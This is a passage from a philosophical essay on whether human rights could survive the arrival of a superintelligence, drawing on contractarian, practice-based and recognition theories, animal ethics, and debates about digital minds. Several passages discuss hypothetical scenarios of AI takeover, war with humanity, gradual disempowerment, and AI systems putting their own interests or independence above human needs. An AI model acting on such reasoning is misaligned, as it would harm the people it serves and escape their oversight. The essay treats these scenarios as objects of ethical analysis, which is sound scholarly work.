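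Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for AI systems that could either win or lose a war with humanity. If a system could win while losing almost nothing, granting it rights would change nothing. They argue that even a superintelligence might take a long time to become that powerful, since wars destroy things worth having and humans could threaten to wreck chip factories. Because owning property might help it get there sooner, they would bar AI systems from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves. They also point out that copies with the same goals might act as a single party, so even a million of them might not keep one another in check.

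Peace could still be a poor bargain for people. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both gain from any settlement that gives each of them more than that. If we raise the machine's chance of winning to 90%, it expects 72% from a war and people expect 8%. A settlement is still possible, but people can get at most 28%, and that maximum shrinks as the machine's chances improve. John Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described such outcomes as "to each according to his threat advantage". Human rights are meant to guarantee everyone a minimum, and nothing in the bargain does that.

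### Agreements that do not depend on power

Rawls designed his version of the contract so that threats could not affect it. He asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, wealth or position. Someone who doesn't know whether she is strong can't use her strength to get better terms. If we extended the veil to cover the machine and the town, each party would have to choose without knowing which of them it was. A sensible chooser would presumably forbid taking farmland, because being a machine that has to build in the desert is better than being a resident who starves.

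T. M. Scanlon used a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong, roughly, if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. To apply the test, we compare people's objections. The residents would die under a principle that let the strong take other people's farmland whenever it was slightly convenient, whereas a principle that forbade this would only slightly inconvenience the machine. The residents' objection is much stronger, and it would be just as strong if they were completely defenceless. A party that can walk away gets better terms in a bargain, but being able to walk away is not an objection to a principle.

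On either test, then, a superintelligence could appear without weakening the justification of human rights. This leaves open whether a machine that has no wish to justify itself to anyone would have a reason to follow the principles.

Rawls took from Hume the idea that questions of justice arise only where everyone can gain from cooperating, and his assumption that nobody can dominate the rest is part of that idea. So although Rawls kept power out of the choice of principles, it still helps determine whether questions of justice arise at all.

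Martha Nussbaum criticized this part of the tradition in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). If justice is a contract for mutual advantage, it may leave out people with severe disabilities, the world's poor and animals, because including them may not benefit the other parties. Nussbaum thought such theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Someone unable to help draft a law against assault may need its protection more than the people who drafted it.

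Contractarians have tried to include some of these people. Lawrence Becker argued that many disabled people can contribute if others make suitable accommodations, and that everyone could gain from insurance that pays for the care of those who can't. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued that people who depend on care contribute by trusting their carers, since trust makes cooperation easier for everybody. Even if these arguments work among humans, they would not persuade a superintelligence that never fell ill and did not need anyone's trust.

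A superintelligence could put every human being in the position of the people Nussbaum was defending, though she was not writing about machines. The woman whose abilities would never develop may have nothing to offer the strong and no way to threaten them. If she still has human rights, then people do not lose their rights by being weak and useless to others, and the rest of us would keep ours even if a superintelligence made us all weak and useless by comparison. A contractarian can avoid this conclusion by denying that the woman has rights of her own, but then human rights were not universal even before the superintelligence existed.

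### What people would still owe one another

The two farmers' schedule still holds after a bear starts drinking from the well. The bear never accepted it and cannot keep to it, but each farmer can still hurt or help the other, so both gain by following it. Hume thought justice spreads in this way, beginning within a family, widening when several families form a society, and widening again when societies deal with one another for mutual advantage. Its rules lose their force only where useful contact stops.

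Contractarianism gives people little protection from a machine too powerful to resist, but it still gives most of them rights against one another. The residents of the town can kill a sleeping neighbor as easily as before, and they need each other at least as much as they did then.

A superintelligence could weaken rights that come from agreement without meaning to. It might arm one person, or pay him so well for laying cables that he no longer needed his neighbours. He would then have less reason to accept rules that protected them. It might also cause a famine, and Hume held that extreme necessity suspends the strict rules of justice. He doubted that anyone would call it criminal if starving people used force to share out bread equally.

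The man who kills his neighbour for the last sack of grain is not sharing anything, and Hume still expected desperate people to stay within what "humanity" permits. But if rules of justice bind people only while those rules are useful, it is hard to say how they are useful to two men with food for one. Scanlon's test handles this case better, because the neighbour could reasonably reject a principle that let the other man murder him for his grain. He has as much to lose as the killer and has attacked nobody, no matter who had taken the fields.

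## The view that human rights are a political and legal practice

In 1948 the members of the United Nations agreed on a list of human rights, and their reason was not that people are able to kill one another. Some philosophers think we should work out what human rights are by looking at this agreement and at what governments, courts and campaigners have done with it since. They study how people use the rights in world politics, much as one might explain a red card by describing what a referee does with it.

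People can hold this view without claiming that humans rank above everything else or share some special capacity. But a practice lasts only as long as people can maintain it, and a superintelligence might stop them from doing so.

### Limits on what states may do

The approach began with John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which is about what foreign policy a liberal society should adopt, including towards societies that are not liberal but treat their members decently. In a passage quoted in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, Rawls says that human rights "restrict the justifying reasons for war and its conduct" and limit a government's authority at home. If a government respects these rights, nobody may justly invade to reform it, but a government that gravely violates them may lose this protection. Because grave violations could justify an invasion, Rawls kept the list of rights short.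 It includes rights to life, personal property and freedom from slavery, but not the right to vote.

In *Human rights without foundations*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz agreed that human rights limit the sovereignty of states, but accused Rawls of confusing sovereignty with legitimate authority. A government that bans kite-flying probably exceeds its legitimate authority, yet its neighbours may still have no right to interfere. For Raz, a human right starts from an interest important enough to give an individual a moral right. That moral right is a human right only if states have a duty to respect or promote the interest, and if a state that fails to do so has no right to exclude outside interference. Both conditions depend on circumstances such as how much states can do and how far outsiders can be trusted to intervene fairly. Human rights therefore depend on the international system,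 although the underlying moral rights need not.

The fullest account of this kind is *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), in which the political theorist Charles Beitz describes human rights as a practice with two levels. States have the primary responsibility for protecting people's urgent interests against common dangers, including those from companies or armed gangs. If a state fails to do this, its failure becomes a matter of international concern, and outsiders who can help have a reason to act. For example, if a government let mine owners work children to death, other governments might publish reports, pay for inspectors or cut off trade. They would consider force only in extreme cases.

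In *The Idea of Human Rights Revisited*, Beitz (2022) distinguishes this practice from international law. He points out that people often argue that the law should add or drop some right, which they could not do if human rights were simply whatever the law contained. He regards the legal list at any given time as a draft. He also allows that people may have moral rights that do not depend on the practice, but his subject is the rights that the practice is about.

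Jeremy Waldron objects to such theories in *Human Rights: A Critique of the Raz/Rawls Approach*. He argues that defining human rights by the proper response to their violation gives too little weight to the individualism of rights and their continuity with rights in national law. If the police beat a woman in a cell, her complaint is about the beating, not about whether a neighbouring country may send observers.

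A superintelligence would make Waldron's objection more pressing. If a human right must be something that outsiders may enforce, the woman might seem to lose hers once outsiders became powerless, though nothing about her or the beating had changed. Beitz or Raz could answer that an abuse can justify a response that nobody is able to make. Foreign governments cannot safely invade a nuclear power that is massacring a minority, but the massacre still gives them a reason to stop it if they can. This answer is enough as long as some outsiders would act if they could, but it is harder to apply to a world in which no state could ever act against anyone.

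### Agreement on condition that no one asks why

The practice has never had an agreed foundation. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, asked thinkers from many traditions what human rights rest on. In his introduction to their answers, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting where someone was amazed that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed about the rights, on condition that no one asked them why. Maritain was sure that his own justification, from natural law, was the only sound one, but he thought he could still agree on the list with people who were just as sure of theirs.

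The drafters of the Universal Declaration worked in much the same way. They included Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher who admired Thomas Aquinas, and P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat who urged his colleagues to study Confucius. Article 1 mentions "conscience" beside "reason" partly because Chang wanted the text to include a Confucian idea of awareness of other people. An earlier version said that human beings had reason and conscience "by nature", but delegates removed the phrase. Brazil proposed saying that God had made humans in his image, then withdrew the proposal. Forty-eight states voted for the final text, eight abstained and none voted against. Because the drafters took such care not to name a ground for human dignity, Article 1 probably mentions reason and conscience to describe people, not to explain why they have dignity.

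Beitz compares human rights to a lingua franca. The original lingua franca was a language that Mediterranean traders used with foreigners, and it was nobody's mother tongue. He prefers this comparison to the view that human rights are the part of morality every culture shares, which he thinks is factually false and hides how much societies would have to change to comply with the doctrine.

An agreement of this kind can survive the loss of any one justification. If a superintelligence arrived, a government that had signed because it thought humans were the highest beings would lose that reason, while governments that had signed on religious grounds, or because they remembered the Second World War, would keep theirs. But the agreement offers little to anyone who does not already accept the list of rights. An indifferent superintelligence might have no wish to communicate with anyone, in which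 case it would lack the kind of motive that led traders to learn a lingua franca.

In the 2026 essay that warned about rights without duty-bearers, Risse argues that disagreement about foundations is likely to be permanent. Philosophers know the main positions on consciousness, moral status and the basis of ethics, and the best objections to each, yet several positions remain reasonable and sharper definitions do not settle the disagreement. Risse calls this a "structural stalemate". Human rights do not avoid it, because anyone applying them has to take a view on what counts as a person, a harm or a free choice. Risse still defends them as a discipline for acting under uncertainty, which requires people in power to justify what they do, let others contest it, answer for it and provide a remedy. Risse says officials should review their rules regularly and be wary of treating a convenient working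 definition as settled truth. Risse also wants them to treat rights as firm limits, not as one consideration among many, where one side could suffer a grave and irreversible loss.

In the farmland case, Kagan's view might require a government to side with a machine of high enough status, but a government that followed Risse's advice would not act on such a contested theory. It would protect the residents' lives, even if the machine had to use a slightly worse building site. Risse says that protecting humans should remain the priority unless there is strong evidence of competing moral claims.

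Risse attributes the stalemate partly to the limited ability of finite beings to make sense of their situation. A superintelligence might do better and could conceivably find an argument that settled the matter against us. People would then need more than uncertainty to support the discipline.

### Whether a right needs recognition

Some philosophers make rights depend on practice much more fully than Beitz does. In *A System of Rights* (1993), Rex Martin argued that a right is an established way of acting or being treated that a society recognises and maintains. Someone whose society does neither may have a morally valid claim, but she does not yet have a right. Derrick Darby went further in *Rights, Race, and Recognition* (2009), denying that anyone has rights before society recognises them. In *A New Philosophy for the Margin of Appreciation and European Consensus* (2021), Tripkovic defends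 a related view of the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments some leeway and considers whether European states agree. On this view, human rights ultimately depend on social practices for their existence, while several different values justify them.

Slavery is the standard counterexample. Neither the law of the American South nor most of its white population recognised a right of enslaved people to be free. It seems obvious that enslaved people had this right anyway and that slaveholders violated it every day. James Nickel, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expresses the usual view that human rights are standards of criticism whether or not officials recognise them.

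Darby accepts that enslaved people lacked the right but denies that this excuses slavery. Slaveholders whipped people, sold their children and worked them to death, and anyone can condemn that without mentioning rights. He also points out that belief in natural rights did little for the enslaved. Men who declared that everyone was born with rights could go on owning people by denying that black people had the quality that supposedly conferred them. To Darby this suggests that being a rights-holder was always a status that societies gave to some people and withheld from others.

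The reply preserves the judgement that slavery was wrong, but it gives up the idea that slaveholders owed freedom *to* the people they enslaved. Joel Feinberg imagined a place called Nowheresville, whose inhabitants are kind and do their duty but have no notion that anyone can claim decent treatment as their due. If a neighbour treats one of them badly, she may think he has behaved terribly, but it does not occur to her that she in particular has a grievance. Enslaved people who said that nobody had a right to own them thought they had a grievance, and on Darby's view they were mistaken about what kind it was. A recognition theorist can say that they were demanding a right and, by demanding it, helping to create it. That is often a fair description of how rights enter the law, but it still makes whether slaveholders wronged the people they enslaved depend on a campaign that had not yet succeeded.

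According to recognition theories, the rights of the farming town's residents depend on whose recognition counts. The residents recognise one another's rights and could go on doing so after the machine took the fields. If they did, the man who killed his neighbour for the last sack of grain would violate a right that both had accepted all their lives. The machine, however, has never belonged to any society that recognises the residents' rights. If its recognition is necessary for them to have rights against it, they have none, just as, on Darby's view, enslaved people had none against slaveholders. People who reject that conclusion about slavery have the same reason to reject it here.

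### Courts that cannot enforce their orders

If a superintelligence seized a town, Beitz's model would require the state to protect the residents and would give other states a reason to step in if it didn't. But a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could defeat all of these states. The residents' right to protection is a claim on their state, and a state can't be obliged to provide protection it is unable to give.

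Other rights would last longer. A government that cannot influence the superintelligence can still refrain from torturing prisoners, hold fair trials and stop employers from beating their staff. As long as the government is strong enough to abuse people, they can still make demands of it.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) asks whether human law as a whole could survive superintelligence. Chesterman observes that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state being able to compel obedience. A superintelligence might foresee every attempt to restrain it, or manipulate the officials in charge. One response would be to make it a legal person, as legislatures have done with companies and, in New Zealand, with a river. People it harmed could then sue it directly. Chesterman thinks that states are free to do this but that at present they shouldn't, because it would let the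 people who build AI systems avoid responsibility for them. Damages against a machine that owned nothing would compensate no one, while a superintelligence might own vast wealth that no court could seize.

Chesterman also considers laws that reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, bans on building self-aware or self-replicating machines, a limited status that would let AI systems act only on behalf of humans, and an international charter to keep national rules consistent. States could adopt any of these while they were still in charge, but none would do much good once they had lost control. Chesterman suggests that people might eventually have to wonder whether the machines "will recognize us".

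Law in general might survive better than this suggests. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system exists where officials accept its basic rules and most people obey the laws made under them. It does not have to control everyone. For centuries, English courts could not try the king, but they still convicted thieves and settled land disputes. The courts near the farmland could likewise keep granting divorces and punishing burglars even if they could not control the machine, as long as it left people enough to live on.

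Human rights law would suffer more, because its purpose is to restrain the powerful, and it would fail where people most needed it if it bound everyone except the strongest agent on earth. Its drafters had just seen what states could do to their own citizens, and they assumed that states were the strongest agents people would face. This is perhaps the closest the practice comes to the assumption of superiority that Risse suspected, but it concerns the power of states, not the worth of human beings.

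### States that no longer need people

States might also keep all their power but lose interest in their citizens. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system attacking them or seeking power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because these systems could not function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines become better at almost every job, including making decisions and keeping people company, institutions that rely on humans will lose out to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has little incentive to give its citizens a say. It could also use AI to shape citizens' beliefs, making it harder for them to organise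 against the state.

Risse (2019) had earlier made a similar point about wealth in *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*. Landowners needed tenants, and factory owners needed people to run the machines and buy the products, but owners of data and algorithms may need hardly anyone. They could withdraw to gated communities where machines grow the food, and everyone else's claims "might go unheeded". Risse adds that the Declaration reflects the experience of the industrial age and assumes a state that can provide services, a public that debates them and a partly organised workforce.

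All of this could happen without any government repealing a right. Courts might still sit and elections might still take place. But officials would lose the reasons they have had to heed those rights, which include strikes, lost votes and the fear that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

The experience of oil states offers some support. Political scientists have long suspected that governments with large oil revenues answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxes. But Norway is rich in oil and has a good human rights record, probably because it was already a stable democracy before it found oil. Rights can evidently outlast some of the need that helped secure them if institutions are already strong. Still, Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so the example does not show what would happen if a state needed nobody.

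Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that scenarios of gradual decline leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. In the versions by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each setback makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts the decline. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. They may also act on a prediction before it comes true, as when customers empty a bank by withdrawing their savings because they expect it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects that the mere prospect of superhuman AI could cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

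Jedlička is surely right that people would resist. But many forms of protest work only because someone needs the protesters. A strike at a factory that has already replaced its workers costs the owner nothing. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while employers and governments still depended on people. Jedlička's argument gives some reason to expect that it would, but does not show that the resistance would win or that a frightened society would respect human rights while it fought. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the decline.

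### The end of a practice

Even if one of these things ended the practice of human rights, that would not show that the people who took part in it had been wrong. The League of Nations fell apart after failing to stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia, and no one infers from this that the conquest was permissible. Similarly, a machine's power to resist arrest would not refute the claims behind human rights. To refute them, someone would have to show that they were never justified, for instance because it does not matter whether people starve.

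One could make a similar mistake about today's practice. Beitz discusses several writers who think the practice largely fails. One of them, the law professor Eric Posner, argues that human rights law has the least effect where people need it most. He thinks these people would live better lives if the same effort went into economic development. That may be a good reason to change the practice, but only because it matters how these people live.

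How much would remain depends on which of these philosophers is right. For Raz, people would keep the moral right underlying each human right, even if no state had a duty to act on it. Beitz can say that their urgent interests would still be a reason to rebuild the practice if anyone could. For Martin, they would have valid claims but no rights. For Darby, they would also have no rights, and we could say only that whoever starved them had done something terrible. If Martin or Darby is correct, a superintelligence could therefore end human rights by destroying the recognition on which they depended, but a far less intelligent enemy with the same power could do so too.

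Some rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would lapse. Article 24 gives everyone periodic holidays with pay, which would mean nothing if no one had a job. This could happen without anyone being wronged. But the right not to be enslaved does not presuppose any institution that a superintelligence could make obsolete, and people would need it most after the courts had closed.

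## Whether a superior being could use humans as humans use animals

Human rights forbid killing a person for someone else's benefit, but people kill pigs for their own benefit every day. Many would defend killing pigs by saying that humans are far more intelligent. If greater intelligence justifies killing pigs, it also seems to justify a superintelligence killing humans.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought this problem to a wide readership in *Homo Deus* (2016), where he asked whether a computer program with superhuman intelligence and power could rightly exploit and kill people for its own ends. Anyone who says no has to explain why people may do the same to pigs. Harari also advised readers who wonder how superior beings might treat them to look at how humans treat less intelligent animals. This comparison predicts how superior beings might behave, and the prediction could come true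 even if the behaviour were wrong.

The moral argument is about consistency. Suppose a farmer thinks she may slaughter pigs because she is much more intelligent than they are. A superintelligence that exceeded her intelligence by as much could give the same reason for slaughtering her, and she can't accept the reason only when it favours her. She has to give something up, but that could be her view about pigs, so the argument doesn't prove that the machine may kill her.

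### Nozick's visitors from another galaxy

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political philosopher Robert Nozick considered a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this position, people may harm an animal whenever that produces more benefit overall, but they may not use a person merely as a means, however much others would gain. Nozick then asked whether beings from another galaxy might have the same relation to humans that humans usually think they have to animals.

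The rule against sacrificing people is ambiguous. It could forbid sacrificing a person for the sake of any being, or only for the sake of beings that rank no higher than persons. As long as no being ranks above humans, both versions forbid the same acts, so people could have followed the rule for centuries without knowing which version they believed. If the second version is correct, the arrival of a higher-ranking superintelligence would not change anyone's status, because the rule would never have protected people from being sacrificed for a higher being.

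Nozick imagined visitors who pass through every stage of moral development that human psychologists have identified and say they then pass through fourteen more. They cannot explain the later stages to humans, but they report that a morally mature being can see that it is permitted to sacrifice humans for its own good. Agar, who wanted people to defer to sincere beings with better moral judgement, might say that we should believe them. Nozick was warier, because a later stage is not necessarily better than the ones before it. Senility, for example, comes only after all the earlier stages of life.

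Another of Nozick's examples is closer to the case of the town's farmland. He imagines that he enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in the only place he can do it, and his swing would smash its skull. He has nothing against the cow. He could touch his toes for exercise instead, but he would enjoy that a little less. Most people think he should touch his toes. Nozick was criticizing meat-eaters, who also have animals killed for a slightly greater pleasure, and who can't excuse the death as a side effect.

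Even if humans were no more to a superintelligence than cows are to humans, it would be wrong for it to starve them by taking their farmland for a slightly better building site when it could have built in the desert. This would be wrong for the same reason that it is wrong for a man to beat a cow with a bat, since both do serious harm for little gain.

### Ways out and what they cost

The farmer could avoid the inconsistency by giving up her claim over the pigs. If she denies that greater intelligence entitles anyone to kill, nobody can use her own view to justify killing her. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suggests that she would lose very little by giving up part of this claim. People in the United States kill billions of animals a year for the difference in pleasure between meals with meat and meals without, which he considers trivial.

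Killing animals for medical purposes is a harder case. McMahan reports that most people would think it permissible to kill an adult chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Someone who believed that chimpanzees have a full right to life would have to let the patient die. She might instead make the weaker claim that chimpanzees may be killed to save a life but not for trivial reasons. The argument that dolphins cannot count for far less than toddlers would support at least this claim. But she would then have to accept, or find some other reason to deny, that a superintelligence may kill people when its own survival depends on it.

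Treating animals better would not necessarily earn humans better treatment from a superintelligence. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a sentient superintelligence might be kind to humans in the hope that its own superior successors would be kind to it, and might judge humanity partly by its moral conduct. Van Belle acknowledges having no empirical evidence for these principles. In any case, an indifferent superintelligence would not care whether humans had been hypocritical in their treatment of animals.

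A meat-eater may say that people have crossed a moral threshold that pigs have not, and that there is no further threshold for a machine to cross. But she then has trouble explaining the status of human beings who will never be able to reason. McMahan makes this problem worse by imagining "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If supra-persons are only our equals, and every human being is also our equal, then a supra-person has the same status as a human being who understands no more than a chimpanzee, even though the mental gap between them is more than twice the gap between an ordinary adult and a chimpanzee. McMahan thinks it looks "too congenial to be true" that there is a single threshold with all of us above it and all animals below.

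McMahan still suspects, like Buchanan, that merely having more of our present capacities would not raise anyone's status. A higher threshold would need a new capacity, and he offers two candidates. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that humans only believe they have, or they might directly experience what others are feeling while reflecting on it from their own point of view. McMahan says these speculations prove nothing, but they partly answer the complaint that nobody can say what a second threshold would be. However, neither capacity comes automatically with intelligence, and a machine that felt the townspeople's hunger as its own would probably not be indifferent to it.

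The meat-eater could also say, with some plausibility, that intelligence was never her reason. Few people think that a physicist may use a slower neighbour for her own ends, or that doctors may take organs from a human being with the mind of a chimpanzee, even to save several lives. If her real reason is that pigs are not human, the consistency argument fails against her. But then she can give a nonhuman superior being no reason not to use humans, which was also the difficulty with Williams's loyalty to humanity.

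### What people's judgements depend on

Psychologists have tested whether people put humans before animals because humans are more intelligent. *Humans First* (2022), by Lucius Caviola and three colleagues, reports six studies with 2,217 participants. When the researchers described animals whose mental capacities equalled or exceeded those of the humans in the same scenario, most participants still prioritized the humans. This held whether the descriptions were of particular individuals or of what was typical for the species. The researchers concluded that species membership was the main reason for the preference.

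Other things being equal, participants gave more weight to individuals with higher mental capacities, so the belief that humans have richer minds partly explains why participants prioritized them. But participants thought mental capacity mattered more when judging animals than when judging humans, so people seem to rank other species by a standard they largely don't apply to their own.

An earlier paper by Caviola and colleagues, *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2020), took its title from Nozick's phrase and reported ten studies with 4,662 participants. Participants were more willing to harm a few animals to save a larger number of animals than to harm a few humans to save a larger number of humans. This was partly because they thought animals suffered less and understood less, but the difference persisted when the researchers described the animals as having greater capacities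 than some of the humans. Participants were most reluctant to harm humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees and pigs. Chimpanzees are surely cleverer than dogs, so familiarity or affection probably influenced that order.

Children are less sure than adults that humans come first. Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, including children aged five to nine, whom to save in a series of dilemmas. Most of the children would save ten pigs rather than one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. The researchers inferred that people probably learn to rank humans so far above animals. That makes the adults' confidence weaker evidence for the ranking, but it doesn't show the ranking is wrong, since people also learn that slavery is wrong.

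The consistency argument addresses only part of what most people believe. Many participants in *Humans First* thought that every individual, human or not, should put its own species first, a principle that would also let a superintelligence favour other machines. Some participants instead thought that humans were more valuable in an absolute sense. That view would avoid this result, but its holders would have to explain to a superintelligence where the extra value came from.

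### What a higher status would permit

Even if a superintelligence had a higher moral status than people, it would be unclear what it would be permitted to do to them. Suppose its interests count 200 times as much as a human's, and it can gain 1 unit of well-being by doing something that makes a person lose 100. If the right act is the one with the best weighted total, the superintelligence may go ahead, because its gain counts for 200 and the person's loss for 100. But if the person has a right against such treatment, it may not, because a right is not overridden just because someone else would gain more.

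The same calculation applies to a pig. If the pig loses 100 units by dying and a diner gains 1 unit by eating bacon instead of beans, the gain outweighs the loss only if a human's interests count for more than 100 times as much as a pig's. A diner who justifies eating bacon this way has accepted a weighting that would also let a superior being kill her for a similarly small gain.

Rights limit when one person may be harmed to benefit others, but few philosophers think they are absolute. McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it is the only way to save roughly a thousand others from murder. He finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing an ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. On these figures, a supra-person ranks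 above a human, but it would still be wrong to kill a human to make one supra-person more comfortable, or even to save its life.

McMahan's figures are modest, and a stronger hierarchy would produce more alarming ones. If the number of beings that must be saved to justify killing a human fell in proportion to their status, five would be enough if each counted for 200 people, and one would be enough if it counted for a thousand. At still higher levels, a human might have to die for something less important than a life, much as laboratory monkeys do now. A right that weakens in this way protects humans little more than the weighted sum did.

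Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, calls what people stand to lose here their "immunity to permissible harm". A person could lose some of this immunity without ever being harmed, if a being came to exist that could harm her without wronging her. Buchanan doubted that superior beings would have this effect. Douglas argues that Buchanan's response fails, but adds that the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse, even if unenhanced humans have less of it.

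That may be true, but it does not help much with human rights. If half of a population gained immunity and the other half lost some, the overall pattern might be no worse than before. But a man in the losing half would have weaker protection against being killed, and his right was supposed to belong to him as an individual.

In a reply to Agar, Douglas also questions whether people would be worse off on balance. Agar reasoned that rhesus monkeys are worse off because humans exist, so humans would probably be worse off if post-persons existed. But humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumed that post-persons would do only what was morally justified. A better comparison is with a world in which humans treated monkeys exactly as they should, which might include compensating them for any harm. It is much less obvious that monkeys in that world would be worse off because humans existed.

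Douglas also argues that even uncompensated harms might not make it wrong to create superior beings. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals will suffer as a result, but many of the persons will have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that the observer should refuse. This argument is about whether to create such beings, so someone could accept it and still hold that the harmed animals had a complaint. It also wouldn't reassure anyone about an indifferent superintelligence, which would neither treat people justly nor compensate them.

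### Digital minds and scarce resources

Even a secure right not to be killed doesn't settle how much food, energy or public money a person can claim. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that machines might have enormous claims of this kind without having a higher moral status than humans. It calls a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", and one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". It concentrates on super-beneficiaries because they need only the same moral status as humans to have such claims.

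Digital minds could benefit more than humans from the same resources. Software can copy itself, run thousands of times faster than a brain and live without housing or medicine. Designers might also give it pleasures that never fade into boredom, or preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" gives an example in which the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year. If all these lives matter equally and there isn't enough energy for everyone, there is a powerful case for giving it to the digital minds.

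Nozick had used a similar idea against utilitarianism. He described "utility monsters" that gain more from every sacrifice than the victims lose, so the theory seems to require everyone to make sacrifices for them. Shulman and Bostrom think that non-utilitarians should worry too. Suppose a government pays every citizen a basic income because machines have taken most of the jobs. If digital minds are citizens and multiply quickly, equal payments will soon fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead tries to benefit everyone equally, the money that would keep a human alive for one more day could support a digital mind for a year. Humans would then starve under an even-handed welfare system, although nobody had violated their right to life by attacking them.

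Favouring humans openly would avoid this, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups. They suggest asking what rules people would accept for one another in the same circumstances. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit births or require parents to prove they could support their children. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make the duplicates share one vote. Applying the same rules to software would not be prejudice. The machine that turned itself into 6,000 voters before the town's referendum would then have one vote in total.

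Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which digital minds have 99.99% of all resources and humans have the remaining 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting this, and humans might do very well, since Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. If total resources grew to 10,000 times what they are today, the human share would equal everything that exists now. They recognise that the arrangement would be hard to maintain, because humans would be slower and fewer than digital minds. Most digital minds could be designed to want to preserve it, but Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about engineering a being's consent in advance. A superintelligence that gave human interests no weight would have no principled reason to leave people even 0.01%.

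The philosopher William MacAskill predicted in the *Guardian* that once people produce the first artificial moral patients, meaning AI systems that matter for their own sake, enormous numbers will soon follow. He wrote that within a few years "their collective interests would outweigh those of all humans on Earth combined". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, quoted the passage in a 2026 article in *Mint* and said that this should be unacceptable to anyone concerned about humanity's future.

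Suleyman thinks granting rights to something far more intelligent than humans would be a disaster, because it would compete with them for computing power and demand more and more independence. He also argues that training an AI system to wonder whether it matters morally could lead it to put its own welfare first, even if it had no inner life. He wants companies to build subordinate, non-sentient systems whose only purpose is to serve people.

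MacAskill and Suleyman may disagree less than it seems. MacAskill's claim is about what would follow if such beings existed, while Suleyman mainly opposes creating them, so someone could accept both positions. But if the machines already existed and mattered morally, the danger of giving them rights would be a reason for humans to protect themselves, and perhaps to regret having made them, but would not show that the machines' interests counted for nothing.

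Large total interests threaten human rights only if rights give way to totals. India has thousands of times as many people as Iceland, and their collective interests are far greater, but India may not take Iceland's farmland. If rights do give way to totals, the threat predates AI, because insects could already outweigh humans. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* puts the number of insects at about ten billion billion. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they count for as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive. The paper takes no side on whether to accept that conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it. Most people would reject it, and they can then reject the same conclusion about machines.

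Other critics fear how people might use the idea. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) worries that giving AI models moral standing would provide an "ethical" pretext for neglecting human needs. These political worries are serious, but they don't show that the claim is false. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) challenge the claim itself. They think present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because these systems operate in swarms. If they are right, the number of copies of today's systems would have little bearing on what anyone owes them, though this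 may not hold for every future machine.

### Self-rule among unequal minds

Humans might keep their status, their lives and a fair share of resources but lose the right to run their own affairs. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler raised this possibility in a 2009 book chapter on whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. Wikler was writing about enhanced humans, but the problem would be at least as great with a superintelligence.

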